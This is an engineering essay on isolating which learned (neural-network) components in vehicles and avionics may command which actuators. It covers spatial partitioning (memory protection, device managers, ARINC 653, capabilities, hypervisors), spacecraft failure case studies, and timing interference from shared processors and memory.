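# Isolating the control authority of learned components in safety-critical control systems

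## Learned components, actuators and control authority

A control system uses hardware and software to keep a physical process close to a desired state. Cruise control does this for a car's speed, and an autopilot does it for an aircraft's flight path. Engineers now build some parts of these systems with machine learning, and a single vehicle may contain several learned parts, each meant to control only some of the vehicle's moving equipment. Isolating control authority means enforcing that division, so that software responsible for steering cannot operate the brakes. Many of the methods come from avionics and operating systems and are decades older than the neural networks engineers now apply them to.

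### The control loop

*Control Systems*, an IEEE reference page, describes the pattern that all control systems share as a continuous closed loop. Sensors measure the state of the process being controlled, which is called the plant. A controller computes a correction, and actuators apply it. An actuator turns a command into force or motion, as a steering motor or a brake valve does. For a car's controllers, the plant is the car moving on the road. The sensors then measure the changed plant, and the cycle repeats.

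According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual of hazard analysis, a controller needs both a rule for choosing commands and a process model, which is its stored picture of the plant. If the process model has a car in Park when it is in Reverse, a correct rule will still produce a dangerous command. The handbook's worked example is an aircraft's brake unit, which needs wheel speeds to pulse the brakes in a skid and switches that register weight on the wheels to brake automatically on landing. Either function can go wrong because of bad data, even if the program that computes the command has no errors.

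A road vehicle might have two learned controllers. A learned steering component controls the steering motor, and a learned speed component controls the throttle and brakes. Both get their picture of the road from one camera network, a neural network that converts images into lane positions and distances to obstacles. A runtime monitor is a checked program that inspects the car's state or a proposed command during operation. It can transfer control of the brakes from the speed component to a fallback controller, a simple verified program that brings the car to a stop. All of this software runs on one computer.

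### Why engineers cannot verify a learned component like ordinary code

A learned component is software whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that used both a conventional controller and a neural network to control a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of an arm that a motor rotates to keep the pole upright. The conventional controller computes the motor command as u = Ke, where e is the error in four measured quantities (two angles and two angular velocities) and K is a row of four gains that an engineer can derive on paper from the equations of motion, using standard methods. The neural network takes the same four quantities as input but has 769 parameters, and nobody can say what any one of them is for. An evolutionary algorithm found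 those parameters by running 250 generations of 50 candidate networks in simulation and keeping the better half each time.

Engineers write control code by hand from a written specification and trace the program back to its requirements. A learned component has no written requirements to trace. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), its specification is the set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser range scan. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. It is also unclear how to write a requirement such as "brake if there is a car ahead" for a learned component, because there is no accepted way to state, in terms of millions of pixel values, that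 an image contains a car.

Researchers can prove that some networks' outputs will not change when an image changes by less than a fixed amount. However, the National Academies judge these guarantees highly restrictive and the methods unable to scale to large, deep networks, so verification has to rely on testing. A network with four inputs is presumably much easier to verify than one that processes camera images, so the hardest component to verify in the example vehicle is probably the one that both controllers depend on.

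Tests are most informative about inputs that resemble them. Training data may have gaps, or may come from a simulator that differs from the road. Training also tends to lower average error by allowing more errors on rare cases, which matter more if those cases become common. A network can also get the right answers by relying on irrelevant features, as when one image classifier used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A car on public roads will eventually meet an object that no training set contained. Engineers can train a second component to detect novelty, but it will miss a new object that differs only in some respect that never varied in the training data. National Academies reviewers concluded that nobody can check before deployment whether the data varied in all the ways that matter.

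Neural networks typically run on frameworks such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, on top of Linux, with many third-party libraries. Nesti and colleagues point out that programmers wrote this code without the practices that safety-critical development requires, and tuned it more for average speed than for the worst case. In the pendulum experiment, the round trip from the protected side of the computer to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 samples, and the control loop allowed 4 milliseconds. The slowest sample met its deadline by about 24 microseconds, but later samples could be slower, because a measured maximum does not prove an upper bound.

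Nesti and colleagues treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and focus on limiting what it can reach. This is a defensible starting point because engineers who cannot establish what a component will output can still try to establish which actuators that output can reach.

### Control authority and the ownership map

Control authority is the ability to set the command that an actuator receives. Leveson and Thomas use height on a diagram to show authority, placing each controller above whatever it commands, and they observe that the diagram alone can expose a bad design. One flaw they list is that several controllers can send conflicting commands to the same device and nothing detects or resolves the conflict. In their aircraft example, both the crew and the brake unit can apply the wheel brakes, so the design lets the crew disable the unit if it malfunctions.

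An ownership map assigns each actuator in advance to exactly one component, its owner, and only the owner may command it. A component can own several actuators or none.

| Actuator | Owner | Declared fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Steering motor | Learned steering component | None |
| Throttle | Learned speed component | None |
| Brakes | Learned speed component | Fallback controller, once the monitor withdraws authority |

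The camera network has no row because it commands nothing, whatever influence it has over the components that do.

The map records what designers intend. The single-writer property is the corresponding claim about the running machine: for every command that an actuator receives, either its owner or a declared fallback controller wrote that command. In symbols, let W(a, t) be the component that wrote the command which actuator a receives at time t. The property holds if, for every a and every t,

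W(a, t) = owner(a) or W(a, t) ∈ fallback(a),

where fallback(a) is the list, possibly empty, that the designers fixed beforehand.

This claim concerns only which component issues each command. A speed component that brakes hard on an empty motorway satisfies it. So does a car in which the fallback controller applies the brakes while the speed component, which still controls the throttle, keeps the engine pulling. A sensible design would cut the throttle at the same moment, but that must be specified as a separate requirement.

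The Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for building robots, already contains an ownership map of this sort. Under ROS's *Class ResourceManager*, only one controller at a time can claim a command interface, the software handle through which a joint or motor gets its commands. State interfaces, which carry measurements, are read-only, so any number of controllers can use them at once. The example vehicle rightly does the same, letting only one component command each actuator but many read each sensor. ROS's *Controller Manager* also lets a designer list fallbacks for each controller. If a controller returns an error during its update, the framework deactivates it and tries to start its fallbacks.

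This arrangement has two limits that matter for learned components. First, the error code comes from the failing controller itself, and a neural network that computes a wrong steering angle will normally return it as a success. Second, the claim is only a record. Controllers in ROS are plug-ins that the manager loads, so a claim restrains code that requests the interface properly but does not by itself stop a stray memory write from the same program.

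DDS, a standard for passing messages between programs, has a looser notion of ownership. eProsima's *Enum OwnershipQosPolicyKind* describes an exclusive mode in which only one writer owns each data item at a time, but the owner can change during operation, and ownership goes to the writer with the highest strength setting. The Object Management Group (OMG), which maintains the standard, has explained that a writer that misses its promised deadline should lose ownership because it would otherwise block the other writers and leave the reader without data. The same reasoning supports handing the brakes to a fallback controller when the speed component stops sending commands. Still, allowing one writer at a time is a weaker condition than the single-writer property, because a component that no designer ever listed for the brakes could become their owner under DDS by having the highest strength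 setting.

### Three ways to affect another component's actuator

Suppose the steering component is faulty. How could it change what the brakes do?

An error in the steering component's code could cause it to write the brake command. The error might send a value to the brake hardware, or it might overwrite the speed component's program or private memory, so that the speed component issues a command the steering component in effect wrote. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) cites a loss of this kind, in which a keyboard buffer on the Phobos I spacecraft overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function.

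The steering component could change data that the speed component legitimately uses. Suppose it sends its planned path to the speed component so that the car can slow down for bends. If that path falsely included a hairpin, the car would brake on a straight road. The speed component would have written the command, as the map requires, and computed it correctly from the data it received.

The steering component could also change the physical state that the speed component responds to. If it swerves the car, tyre friction reduces the speed and the distance to the car ahead changes. The speed component measures both changes and adjusts the throttle and brakes, although no message has passed between the two components.

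Interference by the physical route was a long-standing problem in aircraft. The autothrottle manages engine thrust and the autopilot manages pitch angle, and a change in either disturbs what the other controls. Lambregts, quoted by Rushby, reported that the two functions constantly disturbed each other, a coupling problem "familiar to every pilot". In turbulence or wind shear, it could make both tracking and ride quality unacceptable. The old remedy was to switch the autopilot to a mode that simply held altitude. On later aircraft, engineers reduced the problem to an acceptable level in cruise, but this took difficult and costly development. Among other changes, they made the autothrottle respond very weakly to speed errors so that the two functions no longer worked at the same frequencies.

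Isolating control authority addresses direct writes to actuators. The autothrottle and the autopilot each ran on its own computer and operated only its own controls throughout.

### From separate computers to shared ones

Aircraft normally used a federated architecture, in which the autopilot, flight management and displays each had their own computer system. Faults stayed where they arose because the functions shared very little. The functions did exchange data, but designers could build each one to detect and tolerate an erratic source.

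Running each function on its own processors required a lot of hardware. Critical functions have to survive a processor failure, so each ran on several processors, with four or more for primary flight control, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. By Rushby's count, a large transport aircraft could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions, yet one faulty processor could still prevent take-off because one function could not use another's spare. He argued that the separation also harmed safety. The split between autothrottle and autopilot was largely an accident of history, no higher-level function coordinated the two, and the workarounds added many modes and submodes that confused pilots.

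Integrated modular avionics puts several functions on one shared, fault-tolerant computer system. This saves weight, power and money, but creates hazards that were absent when functions ran on separate computers. A faulty function can monopolise the processor, corrupt other functions' memory or send commands to their actuators. The other functions can do almost nothing to prevent this, because the fault lies in the machine they run on. Designers therefore divide the computer into partitions, which are protected compartments with their own memory, devices and processor time. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from altering another's code or data, or commanding its devices.

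Two functions that share a processor will both stop if it breaks, so designers would let them share only if losing both were not catastrophic. Rushby argues that such functions still need partitions because malfunction is often worse than loss. Designers can plan for a dead processor that leaves the brakes without commands, but a propagating fault may send the brakes wrong ones. Partitions also have an economic purpose. Without them, a fault in the least important program could disable the most important one, so every program on the machine would need the same assurance level (rigour of safety evidence).

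Rushby proposed that a partitioned system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and all communication between partitions runs on dedicated lines. This standard is demanding, but even perfect partitioning protects no better than separate computers. A function on its own computer can still send bad data over a dedicated line or disturb the aircraft while another function is trying to hold it steady.

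Some recent learning-based machines run the neural networks on one computer and the safety-critical software on another. Nesti and colleagues consider this unsuitable where size, weight and power are limited, so they put both on a single board divided into two compartments. The compartment that holds the pendulum's neural network has no direct access to any device in the control loop. Software in the other, protected compartment reads the sensors, sends the state to the network and collects its proposed command. A monitor in the protected compartment then selects either the network's command or the four-gain controller's command for the motor.

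## How hardware and operating systems reserve an actuator for one component

An ownership map needs a mechanism to enforce it at run time. On a shared computer, that mechanism is spatial partitioning. Rushby's 1999 definition covers data in transit as well as in memory, and it explicitly forbids software in one partition to "command the private devices or actuators of other partitions". Most processors treat devices as if they were memory, so the same circuit can protect both.

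### From the program to the brakes

Suppose for now that the speed component writes directly to the brakes and computes a command of 30 per cent braking. The brake unit has a command register, a small storage cell whose contents set the braking force. Most modern processors use memory-mapped input and output, which gives the register an address like any location in memory. The program brakes the car by using an ordinary store instruction to write the command to that address.

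The memory management unit (MMU), a circuit usually built into the processor, intercepts the store and looks up its address in the table for the partition now running. Each entry gives the physical address that corresponds to the one the program used and specifies whether the partition may read, write or execute there. If the entry allows writing, the store goes out on the bus, the shared wiring that links the processor to memory and devices. The bus routes it by address to the brake unit, where 30 arrives in the register and the unit's electronics move the brake valve.

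If a faulty steering component executes the same instruction, the MMU finds no entry for that address in the steering partition's table and blocks the store before it reaches the bus, so the brake unit receives nothing. The MMU also interrupts the program and gives control to the kernel, the core part of the operating system, which manages the partitions. This protection works regardless of why the steering component issued the store.

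This protection works only if partitions cannot edit the tables. Processors have at least two modes of operation. Partitions run in user mode, where the MMU checks every access, and only the kernel runs in supervisor mode, where software can change the tables. User-mode code cannot change the status register that sets the mode, as Krodel (2004) describes in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a research report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Switching between modes is dangerous because a program that returned from a kernel call still in supervisor mode could reach every device on the machine. Rushby notes that design flaws in some processors make this especially hard to prevent.

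The kernel must also swap tables whenever it switches partitions. It saves the outgoing partition's processor registers and loads the incoming partition's, including the MMU registers that determine which addresses the partition can access. If it didn't update the MMU registers when switching from the speed component to the steering component, the steering component would run with the speed component's access to the brakes.

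The same tables protect ordinary memory, so the steering component cannot bypass the check by overwriting the speed component's program. Krodel describes marking code regions as execute-only so that no application can alter any program, including its own.

Restrictions on reading can be looser than those on writing, because barring writes is mostly enough to protect control authority. Blasum, in *Partitioning in Safety and Security*, quotes ARINC 653, the avionics standard for partitioned operating systems, as prohibiting access outside a partition's memory, "at a minimum, write access". Blasum works for SYSGO, which sells such a system, and treats barring reads as a step from safety towards security, since it keeps secrets from an attacker. Rushby sees no harm in letting two partitions read a register in which a sensor periodically leaves a sample. However, some devices clear a register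 or discard a sample when software reads it, so a component with permission to read them can interfere in a small way.

### Devices that write memory themselves

The MMU sits between the processor and the bus, so it checks only the processor's memory accesses. Disk controllers, network cards and camera interfaces usually move data by direct memory access (DMA), in which software gives the device an address and the device reads or writes memory there itself. Such a device can access another partition's memory if faulty software gives it the wrong address or if the device itself is faulty.

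This gap matters more for learned components than for the avionics software Rushby had in mind, because neural networks often run on accelerators that fetch their own inputs and store their own outputs. If the camera network's accelerator can address all of memory, the MMU's tables do little to limit what the camera partition can overwrite.

In 1999, Rushby suggested two physical ways to confine a device to its own partition. Engineers could cut or hard-wire some of its address lines so that it could not generate an address outside the partition, or they could put it on a private bus, with memory that both that bus and the main bus could reach. Larger processors now have an input-output MMU, which holds tables for devices as the ordinary MMU does for programs.

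Microcontrollers, the small processors common in vehicles and machines, generally lack both kinds of table. *Reconfiguring System-Level Protection Through Bounded Delegation in RISC-V MCUs* (Cunha, Martins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute. A memory protection unit in the processor checks the processor's own accesses against a list of address ranges, and further checkers stand in front of the memories and devices. Hardware labels every bus request with an identifier for the software domain that issued it, so the issuer cannot forge the identifier. A checker in front of the brake unit could enforce one rule on processors and accelerators alike, that only the speed component's domain may write to the unit's addresses.

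### Checking the program instead

Software fault isolation reserves an actuator for one component without a protection circuit. Before a partition runs, a tool examines its machine code to determine the destination of each store and jump. If a destination depends on a value known only during execution, the tool inserts an instruction that checks the value immediately before use. Rushby cites a reported overhead of 4 per cent for these checks in an optimised version.

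Software fault isolation requires engineers to analyse every program, or to verify the tool that does so, whereas with an MMU they verify the kernel and its hardware once and can then run any program inside a partition. Rushby thought software fault isolation most attractive where one critical function has a processor to itself and designers want to add a few less important features, because they can confine the additions and leave the critical program unchanged. A learned component with its framework and libraries is a large addition, so verifying the tool is probably the only practical way to use the method here.

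WebAssembly, a bytecode format first designed for web browsers, applies much the same idea. Its runtime checks every memory access against the bounds of the program's own block of memory. In *Beyond Source Compatibility*, Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues (2026) ran ARINC 653 applications as WebAssembly on two different runtimes. They did this for portability, and the operating system still protected the partition containing the program. Using both protections seems sensible, because an error in one leaves the other in place.

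### Device managers

Memory protection restricts access by address, which does not always separate one actuator from another. An MMU sets permissions for whole pages of memory, commonly 4,096 bytes each. If the chip's designers put the steering and brake registers on the same page, any partition that can write to one of them can write to both. Separation is harder in the many vehicles where the processor reaches all the actuators through a single network controller. A partition with write access to that controller can send any message on the network, including a brake command.

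Rushby's solution is a device-management partition that owns the devices and takes requests from other partitions. The manager is trusted to keep its clients' devices apart, so engineers have to verify that it does. Rushby argues against putting the same code in the kernel, because the kernel already needs the strongest assurance on the machine and ought to stay as simple as possible. Krodel describes the choice as a trade-off. A kernel has more direct access to the hardware, while input and output code in a partition is easier to program but requires an extra copy of the data before it goes out.

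The example vehicle needs a brake manager even if the brake register has its own memory page, because the ownership map lists both the speed component and the fallback controller. If both partitions could write to the register, it would keep whichever value was written last, so a malfunctioning speed component could overwrite the fallback controller's command a millisecond after the monitor started that controller. The kernel could remove the speed component's table entry when control passes to the fallback controller, but Krodel recommends that the tables stay fixed once the system has started, since otherwise nobody can guarantee the protection. The brake manager is therefore the only software that writes to the register. It accepts commands from both and forwards whichever one the runtime monitor has selected.

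### Authorised ports and the access table

A manager is useful only if unauthorised components cannot send it requests. Rushby's rule is that one partition should be able to send data to another only if the system's configuration authorises it.

ARINC 653, first released in 1997, uses ports to reserve an actuator for one component. According to Zaeske and colleagues, the standard's partitioning relies on static, mutually exclusive allocation of resources, and the operating system governs access to any hardware that partitions share. A partition communicates by sending messages through its ports, and the configuration determines whether each port leads to a partition on the same processor or to equipment elsewhere in the aircraft. The operating system handles device drivers and addressing, so a steering component cannot address the brake manager unless the integrator, the engineer who assembles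 the whole system, has set up a channel between them.

Rushby also requires each pair of partitions to have its own buffer behind the ports. If two partitions shared one input buffer at the brake manager, one could overwrite the other's command. Where sender and receiver share the buffer's memory directly, the receiver must be designed to tolerate the sender writing anything into it whenever the sender is running. A brake manager should therefore copy a command before checking it, because the value in the shared buffer could change between the check and a second read to forward it.

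With these pieces in place, the designers can write down every permission in the vehicle:

| Partition | Lane and obstacle data | Wheel speeds | Steering motor | Throttle | Brake register | Brake manager's ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Write | None | None | None | None | None |
| Learned steering component | Read | Read | Write | None | None | None |
| Learned speed component | Read | Read | None | Write | None | Write (owner's port) |
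| Runtime monitor | Read | Read | None | None | None | Write (selection port) |
| Fallback controller | None | Read | None | None | None | Write (fallback port) |
| Brake manager | None | None | None | None | Write | Read |

The steering component cannot brake because two cells in its row both read "None." The one under the brake register means that the MMU will block a direct store, and the one under the manager's ports means that the component cannot send the manager a request to brake. A designer who checked only the register column could miss a channel that somebody had added for diagnostics.

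The speed component in this design writes directly to the throttle, so cutting engine power whenever the fallback controller takes over the brakes would require a manager for the throttle as well.

Each component with its own row in the table needs its own partition. An ARINC 653 partition can contain several processes, but Zaeske and colleagues point out that these share one address space. If the integrator ran the two learned components as processes in one partition, they would share a row, and the steering component would have the speed component's access to the brakes.

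### Tokens and static hypervisors

Some kernels distribute access as tokens, called capabilities, instead of keeping it in one central table. The best known is probably seL4, a small kernel with extensive formal proofs. Each of its capabilities identifies one resource and the operations the holder may perform on it. The kernel keeps capabilities in its own memory and programs refer to them by slot number, so no program can forge one. A program must present a capability for the page containing the brake register to get a table entry for that page. It must hold a capability for the brake manager's port to send the manager a request. The MMU still checks each store, and the capabilities control which entries its tables can contain.

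Capabilities make it easy to give a component very few rights, but they also let one program pass a right to another if a channel between them permits it. Designers therefore have to review both how capabilities are initially distributed and which components could later receive them. If the speed component could pass its brake capability to the steering component, the access table would show which component holds which rights only at start-up.

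A hypervisor protects whole operating systems from one another. Static partitioning hypervisors such as Bao assign processor cores, memory and devices to each guest system when the machine starts, and do not change the assignment afterward. On processors with hardware support for this, every address goes through two translations. The guest operating system controls the first, and the hypervisor controls the second. Even if a faulty guest rewrites all of its own translation tables, it cannot reach a device that is missing from the hypervisor's tables.

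This helps with learned components because developers do not have to verify the Linux system beneath a neural network to the standard a braking system needs just to protect access to the brakes. Nesti and colleagues divided the computer in their pendulum experiment this way.

### Clementine and Phobos 1

Rushby cites the loss of two spacecraft as evidence for protecting devices and memory. Other accounts of both losses differ from his in ways that affect the lesson to be drawn.

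Clementine was a probe that mapped the Moon in 1994. In Rushby's account, a fault in its software sent garbage over an unmediated bus, and a device attached to the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. A manager between the software and the thrusters could have rejected the command.

NASA confirms that on 7 May 1994 a computer problem caused a thruster on the Clementine probe to fire until the propellant ran out, which left the probe tumbling at about 80 revolutions per minute and forced controllers to cancel a planned asteroid flyby. The cause of the firing is less clear. *Crash and Burn*, an article on software failures, attributes the loss to a sequencing error that opened the valves of four of the 12 attitude thrusters. *lessons from mistakes*, an engineering article, describes a computer that froze immediately after commanding a thruster to fire. A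 software watchdog was supposed to stop excessive firing, but it could not run on a frozen computer. A freeze is plausible, because the National Academies' *Mission Implementation* records numerous computer crashes on Clementine and too little time to test its flight software.

If the computer did freeze, an access table would not have saved the mission, because the right software had sent a legitimate command and nothing ended it. The engineers of NEAR, a later asteroid probe, drew that conclusion and hard-wired the watchdog. NEAR then suffered a similar crash in which its thrusters fired thousands of times, and the watchdog immediately cut off each firing. The equivalent in a car would be an actuator that carries out a command only while the computer keeps renewing it, and switches to a safe default when the renewals stop.

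Phobos 1, a Soviet probe lost on its way to Mars in 1988, is an even weaker example. Rushby attributes the loss to a keyboard buffer overflow. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, a NASA study of 55 incidents, attributes it to an erroneous command that controllers sent without checking, and classifies the error as operator input. According to The Space Review, a single-character error in an upload on 29 August, combined with a lack of safeguards in the flight operating system, switched off the probe's attitude control. NASA HEASARC's *Phobos 1* also attributes the loss to a faulty command sequence from Earth.

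These accounts agree with each other and contradict Rushby's, so the overflow story is probably wrong, although they may share a source. Memory protection would have done little to stop a bad command sent through the normal command channel. Phobos 1 is better evidence for checking what a command would do before executing it. Memory protection is justified without this example, because without that protection a program can overwrite other programs' memory.

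### Where the protection fails

The most ordinary failure is a wrong configuration. An MMU enforces whatever its tables contain, so if a mistyped entry gives the steering partition write access to the brake page, the hardware will allow the write. In the operating systems that Krodel studied, software generates the address tables from the integrator's configuration tables, either directly or through intermediate data built at start-up. Krodel wants that software included in the safety evidence, and wants independent code to compare the finished tables with the configuration and check for overlapping memory or wrong read and write settings. The linker, which assigns code to partitions, needs similar scrutiny in highly critical applications. Prokop traced 16 per cent of the 55 incidents to configurable data.

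The risk grows when the configuration can change during operation. Cunha and colleagues give the example of a software update in a vehicle or machine, where one domain receives the new software into a buffer and then hands the buffer to another domain for validation. Letting domains change the protection rules themselves is much faster than going through a hypervisor or trusted firmware each time. But the microcontrollers in their survey mainly restrict who may change a rule, not what the new rule may cover. A domain that controls one rule could extend it to memory the domain was never given. Where any matching rule is enough to grant access, the domain could also add an overlapping rule that cancels another domain's protection.

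The fix gives each rule an owner and has the hardware reject any new range outside the limits set by earlier owners. In a prototype with eight rules, this increased the checker-equipped chip's use of logic elements by 7.1 per cent and did not slow normal accesses. In the update example, it cut handover delay by 89.5 per cent compared with going through a hypervisor. Fixed assignments still look preferable for the brakes, because a car has no obvious need to change the owner of its brake register while driving, and the brake manager already handles the one transfer that the design allows.

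A trusted device manager can also have faults. If the brake manager wrote to the wrong one of its ports, or forwarded a command from a component that the monitor had deselected, the MMU would allow the store because it came from the only partition permitted to make it. Rushby compares the difficulty of verifying managers for truly shared devices, such as disks, with that of verifying the main protection mechanism. Krodel mentions designs where input and output code runs in a special system partition, and where the kernel may briefly grant that partition access beyond its own memory. The partition is then effectively part of the kernel, and engineers should verify it as such.

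Hardware faults can break memory protection even when no program tries to violate it. Radiation can flip a single bit in a circuit, which engineers call a single-event upset. Rushby warns that in an MMU with millions of transistors, a flipped bit in a translation register could systematically redirect one partition's accesses into another's memory. He prefers units that check addresses without translating them, because a flipped bit there might permit a forbidden address but does no harm unless a program also uses that address. Most engineers get the MMU that comes with their processor, however, so they can follow this advice only when choosing the processor.

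Software fault isolation seems more exposed, because an upset can corrupt an address after the check has passed. Rushby works out by how much. Suppose a function shares its processor with n others of similar size, and each has a probability p of suffering an upset. Let v be the probability that an upset in one function makes it write into some other function. The n neighbours together contribute upsets with probability of about np, a fraction v of these escape, and about one in n of the escapes lands on the function in question. The total risk to that function is

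p + np × v × (1/n) = p(1 + v),

compared with p on a processor of its own. The number of neighbours cancels out and v is at most 1, so sharing at worst doubles the risk. Rushby expects the increase to be insignificant. The argument assumes that escaped writes land evenly, and a designer with one especially sensitive target, such as a brake register, might not want to assume that.

Conformance to ARINC 653 does not prove that partitioning is robust. A 2020 article by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, quotes the standard's own warning: "It must not be construed that compliance to ARINC 653 assures robust partitioning." The standard defines the interface between applications and the operating system but leaves the implementation open. Krodel found that vendors implemented it in very different ways, some by adapting existing products, and called for a thorough review of each. An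 operating system could offer every port and service in the standard and still let a DMA device write anywhere in memory. Assurance therefore requires evidence about the specific combination of kernel, processor and configuration.

### What the hardware never checks

An MMU checks the address and operation against a table entry, but not the value that the program is storing. A command for needless full braking on an empty motorway therefore passes every check, because the speed component sends its message to a port it may use, the monitor has given no instruction to switch, and the brake manager stores the value in a register that only it may write. The manager could reject an invalid value such as 140 per cent, but 100 per cent is a valid brake command, and whether it is sensible depends on the situation on the road.

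A learned component is more likely to fail by producing wrong output than by stopping. Software produced wrong output in 85 per cent of the incidents that Prokop studied, and stopped in the rest. Those were notable aerospace failures, and few if any involved neural networks, so the figure is not an estimate for cars. But spatial partitioning does not check whether values are correct, so it does not prevent a component with access to the brakes from sending them a wrong number.

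## Keeping one component from delaying another's commands

The example vehicle's access table determines which components can send a brake command, but not when the command arrives. The speed component needs processor time, memory and a path to the brake unit to compute and send the command, and it shares all of these with the other components. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing the timing of the service that another partition gets from shared resources. Under Rushby's definition, that service includes how well the resource performs, as well as how often, how promptly and for how long a partition can use it. Temporal partitioning therefore fails if another component slows the memory down, even if the speed component gets its processor time on schedule.

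### Correct commands that arrive late

If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and a brake command arrives 100 milliseconds late, a stationary obstacle is 3 metres closer than the speed component assumed. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues use the example of a braking command in a self-driving car to warn that a late control output can be useless or even dangerous.

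Accuracy tests do not detect when a neural network's output is late. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran a small image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, an embedded NVIDIA board, with and without other programs loading the board. The device was supposed to complete a cycle every 100 ms. On the general-purpose processor cores, the network took an average of 14.5 ms per image when nothing else was running. Under heavy processor and memory load plus radio and disk traffic, it averaged 104 ms, and the slowest 1 per cent of images took 165 ms or more. Across 30,000 runs on a fixed set of 500 test images, the load never changed the network's outputs.

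Average times can also mislead. At only 25 per cent processor load, the average was 33.4 ms, well within the cycle, but the slowest 1 per cent took more than 111 ms.

### Fixed slots or priorities

The simplest way to share a processor is a timetable that engineers write in advance and the kernel repeats. The example vehicle could use a cycle of 100 ms:

| Time in the cycle | What runs |
|---|---|
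| 0–40 ms | Camera network |
| 40–60 ms | Learned steering component |
| 60–80 ms | Learned speed component |
| 80–95 ms | Runtime monitor, fallback controller and brake manager, in turn |
| 95–100 ms | Spare |

The kernel sets a timer whenever it starts a partition. If the steering component gets stuck in a loop, the timer interrupts it at 60 ms and the kernel starts the speed component as usual. The steering component loses its own command for that cycle.

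This works only while the kernel can regain control. Processors normally block user-mode programs from executing a halt instruction, but Rushby cites reports that some user-mode instructions could hang certain processors. The last resort is a watchdog timer, which resets the computer unless software keeps restarting the countdown. On the Magellan spacecraft, a design fault left a program in a loop that did nothing except restart the countdown, so the timer could not catch the fault.

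Under priority scheduling, the kernel always runs the most important task that is ready. Rate-monotonic scheduling, the dominant version when Rushby wrote, gives the highest priority to the tasks that repeat most often. Let task i need at most Cᵢ of processor time in every period Tᵢ. If switching takes no time and the tasks share no resources, all n tasks meet their deadlines whenever

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

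The right-hand side falls towards ln 2, about 69 per cent, as the number of tasks grows. Higher loads are possible when the periods fit together well, as in the example vehicle, where everything repeats every 100 ms.

The guarantee depends on every Cᵢ being correct. If the steering component has the higher priority and gets stuck in a loop, the speed component never runs. A subtler problem occurs when a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs, while medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority task from running and releasing it. Rushby attributes the 1997 communication breakdowns between Mars Pathfinder and its rover to this problem, called priority inversion. The operating system offered a well-known remedy, which temporarily raises the priority of the task holding the lock, but the mission did not use it.

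Quotas prevent much of the delay that one component can cause another. The kernel can refuse to run a partition's tasks once they have used, say, 20 per cent of the cycle. A faulty component could still use its quota in many short bursts, each requiring a partition switch that takes time from the other components, so Rushby would count the switching time against the component that caused it. Even then, quotas guarantee components enough processor time, but not necessarily before their deadlines.

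Fixed slots also have drawbacks. If an obstacle appears just after the speed component has read its inputs, the component cannot respond until its next slot, almost 100 ms later. Interrupts meant for other partitions take time from the running partition, so either partitions must check their devices during their own slots or the kernel must hold the interrupts back. A partition also cannot call another and wait for the answer, because the other might be faulty. It must leave a request and collect the reply in a later slot. Stopping a partition that holds a lock on a shared device does not free the device, which is another reason to give devices such as the brakes a manager.

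Fixed slots still seem preferable for learned components. Priority scheduling without quotas protects other tasks only if engineers have a trustworthy upper limit on each task's running time, which they rarely have for a neural network running on Linux. Fixed slots protect other tasks without such a limit. Within its slot, each partition can schedule its own tasks by priority, since a mistake there uses up only that partition's time.

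### How memory contention defeats a fixed schedule

Suppose engineers time the speed component on an otherwise idle computer and find that it needs 14 ms. Its 20 ms slot looks generous. On the road, the camera partition runs first and gives up the processor at 40 ms, as it should, but its accelerator continues to fetch image data and network weights from main memory. When the speed component starts at 60 ms, it waits longer for its own data, and the whole computation takes 1.6 times as long:

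14 ms × 1.6 = 22.4 ms.

The timer stops the speed component at 80 ms with 2.4 ms of work left. The brake manager runs soon afterwards, finds no new command and leaves the brakes as they were. If the kernel resumes the speed component where it stopped, the command is ready at 162.4 ms and the brake manager forwards it a full cycle late. While the contention lasts, the backlog grows by 2.4 ms every cycle. Some kernels instead restart each partition from the beginning in every slot so they don't have to store its state. The speed component then never finishes while the contention lasts, so it sends no brake commands.

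No component used more processor time than the schedule allowed. The camera partition and the speed component both stopped on time, but the speed component's slot could absorb a slowdown factor of at most 20/14, or about 1.43. Giving it the spare 5 ms would raise the limit to 25/14, or about 1.79. That fixes this case, but engineers would still need to know how much contention can slow the component.

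In 1999, Rushby proposed that devices be allowed to transfer data only on behalf of the partition currently running. In the example, the accelerator could then use main memory for only 40 of every 100 ms, which would waste much of an expensive part's capacity. The rule is also insufficient on a multicore processor, where several partitions can run at once on different cores.

### Caches, memory bandwidth and the interconnect

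A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Components that share a cache can push out each other's copies, and then have to fetch the data again from slower main memory. Main memory can deliver only a limited number of bytes per second. The interconnect between the cache and main memory is the on-chip wiring and switches that carry requests from cores and accelerators to memory and determine which request goes first.

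Engineers can partition a cache so that each component has its own part. One method, cache colouring, places different components' data at memory addresses that map to different parts of the cache. Engineers can also reserve memory bandwidth by giving each core or accelerator a budget of bytes per period and making it wait when the budget runs out.

In *AXI-REALM*, Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) built hardware that enforces such budgets and regulates traffic on the interconnect. They started from a common arrangement in which cores and accelerators take turns, one transaction each. This favours accelerators, because a core typically requests a little data at a time while an accelerator may request 256 words in one burst. On Carfield, an open-source research platform for cars and similar systems, these bursts lengthened each of a core's memory accesses from 11 clock cycles to 266. A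 test program that only copied data ran at 1 per cent of its normal speed.

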